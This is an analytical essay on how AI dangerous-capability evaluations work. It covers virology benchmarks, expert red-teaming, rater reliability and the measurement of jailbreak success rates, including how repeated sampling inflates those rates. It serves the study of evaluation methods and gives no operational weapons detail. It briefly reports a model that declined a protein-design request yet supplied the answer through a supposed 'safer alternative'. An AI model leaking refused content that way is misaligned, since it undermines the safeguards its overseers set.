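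Kahneman and Klein write that a useful algorithm needs, among other things, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that won't soon change and make it obsolete. AI-assisted catastrophes don't meet these requirements, because there is no record of them from which to estimate a rate, and the models and the ways people use them keep changing. Cyber attacks are common enough that a record of AI's part in them might eventually support a formula, but that formula would not help with biological weapons.

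Dawes's equal weights need no fitting, so an evaluator could simply add up a model's scores on virology, troubleshooting and planning. The total would probably rank a much stronger model above a much weaker one. But Dawes had to know the outcomes, as he did for the 42 couples, to tell whether his formulas worked. A ranking also doesn't show where to set the threshold for danger. Burgess could see in his records that men with fewer than five points usually reoffended, but no evaluator can look up the score at which models start to make attacks possible.

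Expert red-teamers don't meet the conditions for trusting intuition across their whole task either. A virologist who says that a step in a model's plan would fail has probably watched similar steps fail in the laboratory. But unlike the Gibbses' readers, the virologist has never learned whether earlier ratings of overall uplift were right. This is another case of fractionated expertise, and it suggests that red-teamers deserve more trust when they identify particular errors than when they give such ratings, though they may feel equally sure of both.

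Restricting dangerous models makes it even harder to learn from experience. A developer that withholds a model never finds out what attackers would have done with it, just as a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The bail researchers could estimate those missing outcomes because many judges with different standards had handled similar defendants, but few developers release frontier models, and each model differs from earlier ones. Recht notes that if new cases are completely unlike past ones, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict them well. Meehl's evidence therefore can't settle whether a developer should trust the benchmark or the biologists' judgement.

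### Consistency and separate scores

Formulas do well partly because they treat similar evidence consistently, which helps even when nobody knows the outcomes. Goldberg's clinicians lost accuracy by judging similar evidence differently from case to case, and red-teamers can do the same. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, which Kahneman co-wrote, reports that assessments by supposedly interchangeable professionals often differ by 50% or more. The three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 so differently might have agreed more closely if they had worked through the same attack scenarios with the same definitions of each rating. But if all the specialists overlook the same ability, a common procedure will make them miss it consistently.

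Another lesson is to score the parts of a problem before judging the whole. Interviewers tend to form an impression within minutes and then ask questions that confirm it. In 1956 Kahneman had the Israeli army's interviewers score recruits separately on six traits, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty, instead of giving an overall rating. A simple average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better than the old overall ratings had. An intuitive rating made after the separate scores was also useful, and the combination of the two predicted performance best.

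Kahneman and his co-authors turned this into a procedure for business decisions such as acquisitions. In it, decision-makers choose a handful of components in advance, rate each on its own evidence without influencing one another, and discuss the overall decision only after all the ratings are complete. Kahneman and his colleagues also suggest comparing each case with named earlier cases, because people interpret words like "strong" differently.

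Red-teamers could follow the same steps. One specialist might rate how accurate a model's technical advice is, another how well it catches a user's mistakes, and a third how well it plans a long project, each comparing the model with earlier ones. They would rate overall uplift only afterwards. An impressive answer about virology would then be less likely to raise the rating for planning.

The best evidence for this comes from settings where researchers later learned who had been right. Besides army recruitment, one such setting is surgery. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (2025), a review of surgeons' intuitive predictions, found that scoring tools generally predicted better than surgeons, but that tools combining scores with surgeons' intuition did best. The evidence for business strategy is much thinner. A venture capital firm that adopted the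 procedure told MIT Sloan Management Review that it had made some distinctly better investments, but measuring the effect will take years. The case for red-teaming rests on the assumption that first impressions distort judgements of AI models as they distort judgements of people, which seems likely.

Separate scores also don't settle how much each one should count. Under the business procedure, components shouldn't all count equally, because the cost of a new technology hardly matters if the technology doesn't work. Attacks may also have steps that everything else depends on. An average could overstate the danger of a model that is good at many things but can't help an attacker past the hardest step, or understate the danger of one that can.

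## How a scored benchmark produces a result

The makers of a dangerous-capability benchmark score a model's answers against what specialists believe is correct, because there is no record of AI-assisted attacks to check against. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) list the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) among the three publicly described biology benchmarks that developers use most. They think it is much more informative about real risk than the other two.

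### Writing and answering the test

SecureBio wanted to know whether a model could help a virologist whose experiment had gone wrong. Such help requires the kind of tacit knowledge that Polanyi described, which virologists learn more from colleagues than from textbooks. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the organisation tried to test some of it. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research experience (the average was almost six), many of them at an academic conference. The 68 who took part wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work.

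Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with neither writers nor reviewers knowing who the other was. SecureBio also removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image. Each question describes a laboratory situation, and the person or model taking the test has to work out what went wrong or what to do next.

In the usual format, each question comes with several statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the current version has four to ten statements per question. A guess is very unlikely to be right, since even five statements allow 32 combinations.

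Requiring all five statements to be judged correctly also makes scores look low. If mistakes are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get all five right only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), while someone who is right just under 91% of the time will score 61%. The second person scores almost three times as high and makes about a third as many mistakes, but doesn't know three times as much.

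Human experts averaged 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave them questions in their stated specialities. The answer key is the consensus of a few virologists, so the low average partly reflects how often one virologist disagrees with a few others. SecureBio thinks models do better because they have learned from the writing of many specialists and are good at identifying the consensus.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the earliest model to beat the median expert. OpenAI's o3 later scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered. GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April 2026, scored 52.0%, higher than any expert. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% that June. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, gives that model a score of about 61%.

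### Shortcuts and refusals

SecureBio released a second version of the test, VCT-v2, in July 2026. It has 279 questions, and SecureBio describes it as more resistant to shortcuts, which are ways of getting the right answer without the skill the question is supposed to test. For example, the wording of the statements might reveal which ones are wrong, or the text might make the image unnecessary.

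Image questions are especially vulnerable to models that exploit patterns in the text. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models could do very well on many tests of visual understanding this way. They recommend that designers try to cheat on their own tests before others do.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the original VCT and VCT-v2. This is some evidence that it didn't rely much on the shortcuts SecureBio removed. If it had, its score should have dropped on VCT-v2, unless the new questions were easier in some other way.

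These scores are "refusal-corrected", meaning SecureBio leaves out the questions a model refused to answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 36 right and refuses the other 40. Its refusal-corrected score is 60%, but it would score 36% if refusals counted as wrong. The 60% is closer to what an attacker could get after removing the safeguards, and the 36% is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

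The correction works badly when a model refuses a lot. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with especially dangerous pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered, but those few may have been unusually easy. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a refusal. SecureBio found that in some protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 declined to help but then gave a correct answer as part of a supposedly safer alternative.

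### Longer tasks

Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model can plan a project, so developers also use longer tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 includes two that test whether the model can plan the many steps of acquiring a pathogen. SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science helped develop them. Graders score the plan from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable.

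Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one of these tasks and 0.77 on the other, where two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic compared the responses and found that Mythos 5 usually wrote shorter ones than Opus 4.7 and often skipped small steps that earned points under the rubric. The company concluded that the model was not actually less capable.

That is probably right, since Mythos 5 was stronger on most other tests. But a developer that strictly followed the 0.80 rule would have treated the task as a warning sign for two weaker models and not for Mythos 5. Anthropic avoided this by reading the answers and using its judgement, as Meehl's clinicians did when they thought they had found a broken leg. Here the judgement made the company more cautious, but a developer could use the same reasoning to dismiss a high score, and that would deserve more suspicion.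 Asking the model to fill in the missing steps would help settle whether it knew them.

### A contest with 57 people

Another task in the same system card comes from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Since 2018, Dyno has given it to 57 of the strongest candidates in the American job market for machine learning in biology. Each participant receives RNA sequences with numerical scores from an experiment, but isn't told what the experiment measured. They predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones to score as high as possible.

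Dyno grades predictions by how well they rank the sequences, and designs by the score of the best one. Anthropic set two thresholds for notable performance. A model passes the lower threshold if its average score beats 75% of the human participants, and the higher one if it beats the best participant.

Mythos 5 made eight attempts. Its average passed the lower mark for both prediction and design, and for prediction it also beat 90% of the people. One attempt produced a better design than any human had, but the average design score was not as high. Which of these figures matters depends on whether an attacker could test all eight designs in a laboratory and keep the best one. An attacker without a laboratory wouldn't know which design was best.

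One objection is that the humans had a larger budget. They could spend two to three hours on the task, while Mythos 5 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A million tokens costs tens of dollars, while a few hours of a leading specialist's time costs hundreds. Models often do better on hard problems with more computing power, so the comparison may understate what Mythos 5 could do for a well-funded attacker.

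Anthropic also ran a version with 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from Mythos Preview's earlier attempts. Mythos 5 improved on most measures, though not clearly on predicting the scores of all the sequences. This gives the objection some support. But Mythos 5 had the graded reports to learn from as well as a larger budget, so the result doesn't show how much the budget alone would have helped. Running the original task at several budgets would show that.

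### Where judgement enters

People make at least six decisions that determine what a benchmark score means:

- They choose the threat. SecureBio limited the VCT to virology methods that could also be misused and closely related ones, and left out a small amount of material as too hazardous. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on it but 64.7% on the separate test about dangerous human pathogens.
- They write the questions. The makers of LAB-Bench produced some of theirs by inserting errors into published laboratory instructions. Ho and Berg doubt that these resemble real errors, and note that an attacker could simply look up the correct instructions.
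- They decide which answers are correct. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Asking one more virologist wouldn't settle these, given how rarely individual virologists match the key.
- They choose whom to compare the model with. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, but its human reference is the average PhD-level biologist, who scores below 14%. A model can score far above that without being as good as the specialists.
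- They decide how hard to push the model. Reflection AI used each model's highest reasoning effort but limited it to about 65,000 tokens at a time, and gave no credit if a model ran out before answering.
- They set the cut-off. Anthropic calls a VCT score notable if it matches the experts' average of 0.221, which at least has a clear meaning. OpenAI tested how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. But as Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company, it has no threshold yet for what would be concerning.

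Different choices could produce a different result from the same model. Outsiders can at least examine these choices if the developer publishes them, and evaluators can keep them the same across models.

### How much a three-point lead means

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher on the VCT than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The lead could be luck, because the test's 322 questions are a sample of those virologists could have written, and another sample might have favored the older model.

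If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 61% on 322 questions, this is √(0.61 × 0.39/322), or about 2.7 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or about ±5 points. On a much larger set of similar questions, the model might plausibly score anywhere from 56% to 66%.

The margin on the gap between two models' scores is wider than the margin on either score, because chance affects both. If the older model had scored 58% on a separate set of 322 questions, the margin on the gap would be about 7.6 points, more than twice the gap. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 2,000 questions for each model, and SecureBio needed 68 virologists to produce 322.

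Because both models answered the same questions, evaluators can compare them question by question and ignore those that both got right or both got wrong. A three-point lead amounts to about ten questions. Suppose the newer model got 15 questions right that the older one missed, and the older one got 5 right that the newer one missed. If the models were equally good, each of those 20 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen only about 4% of the time, so the lead would probably be real.

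Now suppose the split was 55 to 45. The newer model would still lead by ten questions, but 100 flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The total scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one applies.

Even long tests can't reliably distinguish models with very close scores. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) describes a test with 899 questions and warns that gaps below about 2 points could be chance. Reflection AI's report on its model Beam used only the 107 questions in VCT-v2 that don't need an image. Beam scored 52% and the leading model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. With so few questions, Beam's margin of error is more than 9 points either way, so its third place is little evidence that it has less virology knowledge than GLM-5.2.

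Models can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators repeat the test and average the scores. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 at least ten times and reported 52.0% ± 0.3%. That margin is too small to include the uncertainty from which questions happen to be on the test, which by itself adds about 5.5 percentage points either way. More runs would reduce only the 0.3-point margin.

### Software errors and leaked answers

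A harness is the software that gives a model its questions and tools and collects its answers. Reflection AI found that its harness was marking some correct answers as missing. The instructions showed the answer format with a dollar sign in front of a placeholder, and some models copied the dollar sign into their answers. The company fixed this by removing the sign before marking. Anthropic found that a few tool errors had affected its tests of Claude Opus 4.8 and published corrected scores, which were only slightly different.

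Errors like these usually lower scores, because an answer that the software can't read earns nothing, so they can make a model look safer than it is. They are also hard to notice from the total alone, since a model whose answers are rejected because of a dollar sign gets the same zero as one that knows no virology.

Contamination can make a score overstate how well a model would do on new problems. If the test questions and their answers were in its training data, the model may remember the answers instead of working them out. Dyno's RNA sequences and the measurement behind them are unpublished, so Anthropic has good reason to think they weren't in Mythos 5's training data.

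OpenAI took the same precaution with Bio-Probe, a test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It collected results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. This test is better protected from contamination than the VCT, but because it has only 21 results, its scores depend much more on luck.

### When a test stops being useful

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation more narrowly, as concerning only whether a test still separates the top models. They call a test saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the models are indistinguishable but not close to that score, the researchers call the test stagnant, because better models might still pull ahead.

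In a study of 60 language benchmarks, nearly half were saturated. Older tests were saturated more often, and those written by experts less often. Keeping the questions private made little difference, but this finding is weak because only four of the 60 tests were private.

Models started to beat the experts on the VCT in 2024, so its results began to reassure developers less, though it could still measure progress. Most public biology benchmarks were saturated by June 2025, but Ho and Berg still considered the VCT an exception because its scores had plenty of room to rise. Scores have since risen from o3's 43.8% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%.

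It is unclear how much further scores can rise. If the answer key were wrong on a tenth of the questions, a virologist who answered every question correctly would score only about 90%. A model that improved at virology could even lose points by giving the right answer where the key had the wrong one.

### Why order is more reliable than level

Benchmarks are usually better at ranking models than at measuring how good any one of them is. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for two well-known collections of labelled images and ran existing models on them. On ImageNet, the larger collection, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order.

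The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They thought it unlikely that developers had tuned their models to the old images, because later models, which had had more chance to adapt to the old test, lost less accuracy than earlier ones. The small, unintended difference in difficulty changed every score by more than the gap between many rival models.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka argue that ImageNet scores don't carry over to other image tests, but that models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on those tests too. They therefore accept rankings as the safer conclusion to draw from it. Language tests can also produce stable rankings. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* repeatedly scored models on a random half of its questions, and the leading model stayed first 94% of the time.

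Koyejo warns in *Compass and certificate* that rankings can be distorted by saturation and by training that prepares some developers' models for a test more than others'. Rankings may also change with the subject. Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other models and ranked it first on dangerous human pathogens, joint third on virology and eighth on general molecular biology. Each test has only 100 to 200 questions, so part of the variation is probably luck. But it would be risky to assume that the model with the best virology score is also the best at everything else an attacker needs.

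A developer choosing between two versions of a model often needs only a ranking. To apply a capability threshold, the developer needs to know how capable the model is, because the decision is whether it is dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. A ranking can't settle this, since the models in it could all be harmless or all be dangerous.

If the threshold for stronger safeguards were 60% on the VCT, GPT-6.2 Astra would barely reach it. If virologists then wrote new questions that turned out to be harder by the same margin as the new ImageNet images, its score might fall to about 49%. The model would no longer qualify for the safeguards, even though its abilities would be the same and it might still score higher than every other model.

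Comparing models with people on the same questions partly solves this, since harder questions should lower both scores. Anthropic's threshold for the VCT works this way and would fall with the human average if SecureBio tested people on the new questions too. The comparison still depends on who takes the test, and it would show only that a model knows more than they do, not how much that knowledge would help an attacker.

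## How expert red-teaming produces a verdict

An expert red-teamer chooses each question after reading the model's last answer, whereas a benchmark puts the same questions to every model. Two specialists testing the same model can therefore have very different conversations with it, and their verdicts depend on their skill and instructions as well as on the model.

### The first red teams

OpenAI began inviting outside experts to test its models in 2022, with the image generator DALL-E 2. It chose experts to suit each model, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. For GPT-4 in 2023, the company prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, it put more emphasis on misinformation and bias.

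Other developers also turned to specialists. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, told a US Senate forum that his firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been working with model developers since February 2023. The firm red-teamed their models for biological misuse, wrote tests the developers could reuse and ran controlled experiments.

In Anthropic's first biosecurity project, leading experts spent more than 150 hours with its model over six months. They used a private interface without the monitoring and filters that applied to customers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), they began by defining which information was dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how often the model would have to get it right. An attack usually needs many correct pieces of information in a row, so one alarming answer is weak evidence that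 a model is dangerous.

The experts found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level, though in most areas it seldom did. Anthropic concluded that the help a model could give an attacker was probably small but growing fast, and that serious risks might arrive in two to three years. The company now treats its models as having CB-1 capabilities, which roughly fits that forecast, although it does so partly as a precaution. Anthropic kept the detailed findings secret, so outsiders could not check how the experts had reached them.

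### From recruitment to decision

A weapons project requires more than biology, so developers recruit people with different skills. For one exercise in June 2026, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and someone skilled at using language models. A biologist working alone might recognise a bad answer but not know how to get a better one from the model, and might misjudge whether a plan to buy equipment would attract attention.

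The developer then tells the testers what kind of attacker to imagine. Many briefings describe the attacker vaguely, which Zhang argues makes evaluations hard to compare. If one panel imagines a lone graduate and another imagines a funded laboratory, they could rate the same conversation differently and both be right. He proposes that evaluators write down six things about the attacker before they start: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

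Instructions can also be too narrow. Ahmad and colleagues describe two styles, one in which testers explore freely and another in which they follow set threat models and a set reporting format. The structured style makes results easier to compare, but it directs testers towards dangers the developer has already thought of.

Developers must also decide which version of the model to give testers. An early version can show abilities that safeguards later hide, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that unfinished models are often less helpful and harder to use, so testers may underestimate what the final model can do. For its June 2026 red-teaming, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version that it considered representative.

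Testers then probe the model. A tester might ask for a plan, question its weakest step and see whether the model repairs that step, defends it or produces something worse. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that subject specialists and language-model specialists would together need at least 100 hours to understand what a model can do in one field.

Testers keep notes as they go. OpenAI typically asks them to record the prompts and responses, the type of risk, a rating of how serious it is, and their reasons for that rating. The reasons are especially useful because they let someone else disagree with the rating without repeating the whole conversation.

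Anthropic's panels score uplift and feasibility on standard rubrics. Feasibility is whether the resulting plan would work. A model that saved a team weeks of work on a plan that would fail could score well on uplift and badly on feasibility.

A more detailed rubric divides the judgement into smaller ones. For a study of its model Beam, Reflection AI worked with the consultancy Nemesys Insights and two outside influenza specialists to list 14 things a laboratory protocol needs to succeed. They weighted each by its importance and took the order of the steps into account. One specialist then scored the protocols that participants had written with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The Beam group scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only one grader, it is impossible to tell how far the scores depended on that person.

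Finally, someone summarises the evidence for the person who decides. At Anthropic, the company's specialists write up the findings and collect comments from colleagues, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the determination. By then, many hours of conversation have become a few ratings and some paragraphs of explanation. Whoever writes the summary has to decide whether to mention an expert who disagreed with the rest or report only the median rating.

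### What experts notice

Specialists can find errors that everyone else would mistake for competent work. The chemists who tested Mythos 5 in June 2026 caught mistakes in the quantities it calculated. They also told Anthropic that the model presented numbers with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up, so the only way to tell was to recalculate them.

A benchmark could mark such a number wrong, but the total score wouldn't show how much the mistake would hinder a particular user. A novice might build a whole project on an error that an expert might correct in minutes. This helps explain Anthropic's finding that people with more expertise got more out of the model.

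Experts can also judge whether a plan makes sense as a whole. Red-teamers found that Mythos 5 tended to choose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and that it underestimated how laboratory failures accumulate. If a plan has ten steps and each works 80% of the time, the plan works only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Such a plan could still score well on a test that grades each step separately.

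Some weaknesses appear only when a tester watches the model carry out a task. Anthropic's outside red team noted that the model often spotted scientific flaws in a request but carried it out anyway. The model would have received full credit on a multiple-choice question about such a flaw. In long sessions it also lost track of constraints that testers had set earlier, though Anthropic expects better software and prompting to reduce this.

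Open-ended testing can uncover dangers that nobody had written a question for. Testers of GPT-4o's speech features found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues think outside testers are most valuable when a system is so new that nobody knows what a good benchmark for it would measure. Once testers find a problem, the developer can write an automated test for it and run that test on every later model.

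But red-teamers also miss things that don't occur to them. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models from 324 crowdworkers. They saw no attempts to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the training data had included code, and suspected that a more specialised group would have tried this.

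### How far raters agree

Ganguli and colleagues also measured how well people agree when they rate the same red-team conversation. They chose 1,000 conversations at random and had three reviewers rate each from 0 to 4 for how successfully the attacker had made the model say something bad. They compared these ratings with one another and with the attacker's own.

They used Fleiss's kappa, which measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance:

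κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 for the five-point ratings. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced each rating to a yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. If half the conversations counted as successes, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two reviewers agreed about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

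These raters judged whether a chatbot had said something bad, and few of the conversations required technical knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues said they didn't know whether their crowdworkers could evaluate an answer about explosives. Weapons specialists could evaluate one, but they have the harder job of judging how much a model would help with a project lasting months.

No one appears to have published a measure of how much weapons specialists agree when they rate AI models. The evidence consists of scattered cases, such as the three chemists who disagreed about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* says that the experts who tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached "mixed" conclusions, and that some saw improvement in its knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation.

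Scientific peer review is the closest activity to expert red-teaming that researchers have measured thoroughly, since reviewers are also specialists who read something complicated and give it an overall rating. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average reliability of 0.34. This means that differences between manuscripts accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings, and disagreement between reviewers for the rest. Average kappa, from the studies that reported it, was only 0.17.

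Even 0.34 may be an overestimate, because larger studies tended to find less agreement. Grant reviewers may agree even less. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites reliabilities between 0.19 and 0.23 for a single reviewer, but it also cites one study that found 0.80 after accounting for more of the process's complexity.

Some researchers think that kappa makes reviewers look worse than they are. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* recommends other measures and finds substantial agreement about which papers to accept, though not about which to reject. Kappa can be misleading when most ratings are the same. If two reviewers each reject 90% of papers, they will agree on 82% by chance, so agreeing on 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Kappa could mislead in the same way if red-teamers rate nearly every model as a 2.

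Choosing reviewers more carefully may not improve agreement much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian research funders and found that factors such as reviewers' experience and expertise mostly had small effects on agreement.

Red-teamers might agree even less than peer reviewers do, because reviewers all read the same manuscript while each red-teamer sees different answers from the model. But a rubric that clearly defines each rating could increase agreement. So 0.34 is only a rough guide, though it's a better starting point than assuming that experts agree.

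### Averaging several raters

A panel's average is more reliable than one person's rating because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose each rating is the model's true value plus an error. Let V be the variance of the true values across models, which measures how widely they differ, and let E be the variance of one rater's errors. The reliability of a single rater is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences:

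r = V / (V + E)

When *k* raters make independent errors, averaging their ratings leaves V unchanged and divides E by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore V / (V + E/*k*). The first equation implies that E/V = (1 − r)/r, and substituting this gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

R = *k*r / (1 + (*k* − 1)r)

With r = 0.34, the reliability of three raters is 1.02/1.68, or about 0.61, and that of ten is 3.4/4.06, or about 0.84. A reliability of 0.90 requires 18 raters. The first few additional experts help most, so going from one rater to three improves reliability more than going from three to ten.

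Combining experts' ratings works only if their errors are independent. Experts who discuss a model before rating it may all move towards the most confident person's view, and ten such ratings could contain little more information than one. Asking for ratings before the discussion avoids this.

Shared blind spots are harder to fix because they look like agreement. Suppose true differences between models account for only 0.24 of the 0.34, and the other 0.10 comes from a mistake all the experts make. Two panels of ten would still agree closely, with a reliability of 0.84. But only about 59% of the variation in their averages would reflect true differences between models, and adding more experts with the same blind spot could never raise that share above 71%.

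Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. If the true variance between models were half as large and the experts made the same errors, one rater's reliability would fall from 0.34 to about 0.20, and three raters' from 0.61 to 0.44. A small panel is therefore least reliable at judging whether a new model is slightly more dangerous than the last one, which developers often need to know.

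### Other reasons verdicts differ

Testers vary in how well they draw out a model's abilities. Ganguli and colleagues estimated each crowdworker's skill and found that some were especially effective. A low uplift rating could therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester didn't know how to use it. Pairing biologists with people who know language models well makes the second explanation less likely.

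The length of an exercise can also change the verdict. A plan that looks impressive after an afternoon may prove flawed after a week of checking, and an unhelpful model may become useful once the tester learns how to ask. But long exercises are expensive, and developers now release models every few months. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a warning from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about the resources that frequent human red-teaming requires.

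Payment could influence a verdict too, because a contractor who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid embarrassing the client, even if nobody asks for a favourable result. SecureBio has published rules meant to limit this influence. It sometimes accepts money to cover the cost of an assessment, but it discloses the payment and never makes it depend on the result. Developers can review its public reports in advance and flag confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. These rules protect the content of a report, but a developer can still choose a different evaluator next time.

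Secrecy makes all these problems harder to detect. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that many red-teaming campaigns happen in private and end in a terse summary that nobody could reproduce. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes the same criticism of expert uplift trials, though it considers these trials the most relevant evidence on biological risk. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full record of a successful exercise could help an attacker. A second panel could still repeat the exercise under the same security rules, and the developer could publish how closely the two panels agreed without revealing what either had asked.

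Vaccaro and colleagues also object that red-team reports rarely compare the results with what the same people could do using ordinary tools. Without that comparison, an expert has to imagine how the work would have gone with only a search engine. Anthropic has since included a comparison in some exercises. In June 2026 it gave seven chemists the model and three others only the internet. Three people are too few to show how much chemists usually differ.

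In some exercises, the experts grade their own work. Anthropic reports that red-teamers who had guided Mythos 5 in producing attack scenarios also rated how feasible those scenarios were. People may be too generous to a plan they have spent hours on, or they may know about weaknesses that an outsider would miss. Agreement rose when Ganguli's team left out the attackers' ratings, which suggests that people see their own attempts differently than others do, but it doesn't show who was right. For its uplift trials, Anthropic had outside experts grade the results independently.

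### Experts as forecasters

Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee accurate expectations about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Respondents predicted when various AI capabilities would arrive and how those capabilities would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people.

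One of those capabilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model could do this. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but in April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it.

The experts underestimated the speed of progress by at least five years on something they considered very dangerous. The superforecasters made much the same mistake, so it wasn't limited to biologists. A red-teamer with similar expectations might ask questions that are too easy, or stop before finding out what the model can do.

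A later survey found the opposite error. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial of whether mid-2025 models helped novices do three laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to models would complete all three, but only 5.2% did. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain.

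Experts therefore underestimated the models on a written test and overestimated them in the laboratory. These were forecasts about models in general, whereas a red-teamer has the advantage of seeing a particular model's answers. But an overall uplift rating is also partly a forecast, because it concerns what someone else would later achieve with the model. Spotting a wrong calculation requires no forecast, which is another reason to trust experts more on particular errors than on overall ratings.

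### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Developers and researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful response from a model. These rates usually come from red-teaming a model's safeguards rather than its abilities. They are harder to compare than benchmark scores because different teams often count different things.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study in which a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. For the new attack, the study's researchers had generated 392 responses to each harmful request and judged the one that a scoring program rated highest. For the older attack, they had judged a single response. The extra tries alone could make an attack look far stronger. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful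 response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times to a version of Meta's Llama 2, without using any special attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of 17 specialised attacks had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

The choice of requests also affects the attack success rate. One collection of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps, and a model's answer to it would count as a successful attack even though answering isn't dangerous.

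Research teams also have to decide whether each response is harmful, and they usually use software to do this. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on identical responses from two models. On 520 responses from Llama 3, one judge gave an attack success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. The first missed many examples of fake news and fake reviews, while the second counted refusals that mentioned bombs as harmful. The two judges also gave conflicting results on whether Llama 3 was easier or harder to attack than Llama 2. A researcher who labelled the responses by hand found little difference between the models, though another person might have labelled some of them differently.

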